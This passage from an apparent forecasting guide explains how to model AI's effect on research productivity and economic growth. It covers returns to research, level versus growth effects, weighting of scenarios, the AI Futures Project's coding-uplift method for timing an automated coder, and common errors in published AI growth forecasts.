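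An acceleration in AI software may also fail to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could improve very quickly at the narrow ones without improving much at the broad ones. In the worked example, r is only 0.32, so even full automation of research would not cause an explosion on its own.

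### Which values of φ and r are defensible?

r is probably between 0.2 and 0.5 for the American economy and between 0.4 and 2 for AI software. Any other field needs an estimate from its own data. Without such data, the range has to run from about 0.15 (corn) to 5 (computer chips).

When AI raises research productivity, the forecaster also needs separate estimates of λ and φ. In the worked example, a λ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.38 fit the past equally well, but the boost to growth from a single doubling of research output then fades five times more slowly. After 30 years, technology is 37 percent above its old path instead of 19 percent. If growth stayed doubled for good, it would be 47 percent above. Over 30 years, uncertainty about crowding therefore matters nearly as much as whether the boost to growth is temporary or permanent.

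A forecaster without good evidence on λ should therefore run the calculation with several pairs of λ and φ that each fit the past data.

### How long is the forecast compared with the transition?

The table shows how far technology is above its old path in the worked example, with λ back at 1.

| Years after the doubling | Faster growth fades from the start | Growth stays doubled for 20 years, then fades | Growth stays doubled for good |
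|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 percent | 6.7 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| 30 | 19 percent | 42 percent | 47 percent |
| 100 | 25 percent | 61 percent | 263 percent |

Someone planning for the next five years can ignore the difference between a level effect and a growth effect, because it is about 1 percentage point over that period. A small error about what AI doubled would matter more. Over a century, the gain differs tenfold depending on which effect applies.

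To apply this elsewhere, the forecaster can multiply the length of the forecast in years by λn. If the result is below 0.2, a lasting doubling brings at most about a fifth more than a fading one. If it is above 1, a lasting doubling brings more than twice as much, measured on a log scale. In the worked example, the result reaches 0.2 after 5 years and 1 after 25 years.

AI software reaches the two points much sooner, after five months and two years. Kwa estimates that computing power at AI labs triples every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year and makes λn about 49 percent instead of 4. If r is 1 and better software does not add to research input, a doubling with a fading effect puts software 22 percent above its old path after six months, and one with a lasting effect puts it 28 percent above. The gains are 39 and 64 percent after one year, and 63 and 169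 percent after two. A two-year forecast for AI software therefore depends on the type of effect about as much as a 25-year forecast for the economy does.

If the growth of research input is unknown, a forecaster can estimate it roughly from budgets and staff numbers. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to show whether the forecast is short or long.

### How to combine the cases

The evidence will rarely show which case applies, so the forecaster should give each a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the faster growth has a 60 percent chance of fading from the start, a 30 percent chance of lasting 20 years, and a 10 percent chance of lasting for good. The average gain is then 28 percent after 30 years and 59 percent after 100.

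Averaging the assumptions instead and running the model once would understate the long-run gain in this example. Research productivity would keep rising by 1.6 percent a year for 20 years and by 0.4 percent a year after that. The model would then give a gain of 27 percent after 30 years, almost the same as averaging the outcomes, but only 49 percent after 100 years. Growth compounds, so a case with much faster growth raises the average outcome by more than a case with slower growth lowers it.

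The most likely gain after a century is 25 percent, but the average is 59 percent, and nearly half of that average comes from a case with a probability of 10 percent. Moving 5 percentage points of that probability to the fading case lowers the average to 47 percent. A forecaster should therefore publish the separate cases along with the average.

For AI software, averaging the assumptions can hide whether progress will slow down or accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 1, the first doubling takes a year, and r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. After four years, software is 5 times as good in the first case and 187 times as good in the second. With the average r of 1, it is 16 times as good and keeps doubling every year, which happens in neither case. If r is 1.5, the equation reaches infinity within the fifth year, so the average outcome is no longer meaningful.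 The useful forecast is the probability that software passes a given level by a given date.

New data should change the probabilities, but slowly at first. In the worked example, the forecaster starts with a 40 percent chance that growth stays doubled for at least 20 years. Suppose they can measure technology's lead over its old path with a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is optimistic because nobody can observe the old path. A measured lead of 6.7 percent after five years raises the probability only to 44 percent, while a lead of 14 percent after ten years raises it to about 85 percent. During the first 20 years, only evidence about the cause of the boost, not measurements of the lead, can help distinguish a boost that lasts 20 years from a permanent one.

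### How the AI Futures Project changed its method

The AI Futures Project faced several of these problems in 2026 when it tried to predict the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group still based this forecast on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon such an AI would need from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

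The group concluded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, therefore give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They also use company revenue and keep time horizons as a third method. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

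months until arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a needed uplift of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028.

Uncertainty about the target now matters much less. Raising the needed uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the automated coder's arrival by less than four months. The doubling time and today's uplift matter more. The automated coder arrives in November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

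The starting value of 2 is a judgement based on evidence about different things: Anthropic's staff survey, METR's timing of developers' tasks, and a private estimate for all AI research labour. The growth rate is based on Anthropic's surveys, which show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. They reason that exaggeration by staff should not affect the doubling time much unless it has been growing. That holds if staff always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. But if they overstated uplift itself by 20% in both surveys, the true values were 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time before the adjustment for Mythos was only 1.2 months. Because uplift started so close to 1, a small error in the first survey can change the forecast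 a great deal.

The switch was still an improvement, because uplift is closer to what the forecaster needs to know. Uplift is poorly measured, while the quantity it replaced was measured fairly well, but its target is clearer. However, the simple formula only predicts when AI will reach a certain ability. The group's full model forecasts what happens afterwards, and it includes the effect of automation on research and, since August, the time labs need to train new models.

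All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Three months later, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

### Common errors

Several errors are easy to spot in a published forecast:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
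| Treating a faster task as faster research | The headline number comes from timed tasks or lines of code, with no step that converts it into research output. |
| Counting the same AI twice | The forecaster raises both research productivity and research input for the same systems. In the worked example, two doublings instead of one turn a final gain of 25 percent into 56 percent. |
| Taking λ from one source and φ from another | Multiplying r by the past growth of research input does not give the past growth of technology. |
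| Treating any feedback as an explosion | The forecaster explains how AI improves AI but gives no value for r. |
| Mistaking a level effect for no effect | The forecaster compares growth with its old rate and ignores the level. |

Another common error is to express a level effect as an annual rate and then extend that rate. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the additional annual growth predicted by banks, international organisations and academics. It gives 0.15 percent a year for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which is correct up to 2035. Extending that rate to 2075 would give a gain of almost 8 percent. Penn Wharton's own figure for 2075 is 3.7 percent, because it expects AI's contribution to peak in 2032 and then decline.

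The opposite mistake is to forecast a permanent rise in growth without a lasting cause. Cunningham quotes a 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, raising output by 18 percent over ten years. The forecast also adds a percentage point to growth "in perpetuity" because the same workers innovate faster. In the worked example, a single 30 percent rise in research productivity adds 0.4 points to growth at first and eventually makes technology about 9 percent better than it would otherwise be. An extra point of growth for a century would make it 2.7 times as good. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek could still be right if AI keeps improving or φ is close to 1, but the 30 percent gain alone does not justify a permanent rise in growth.
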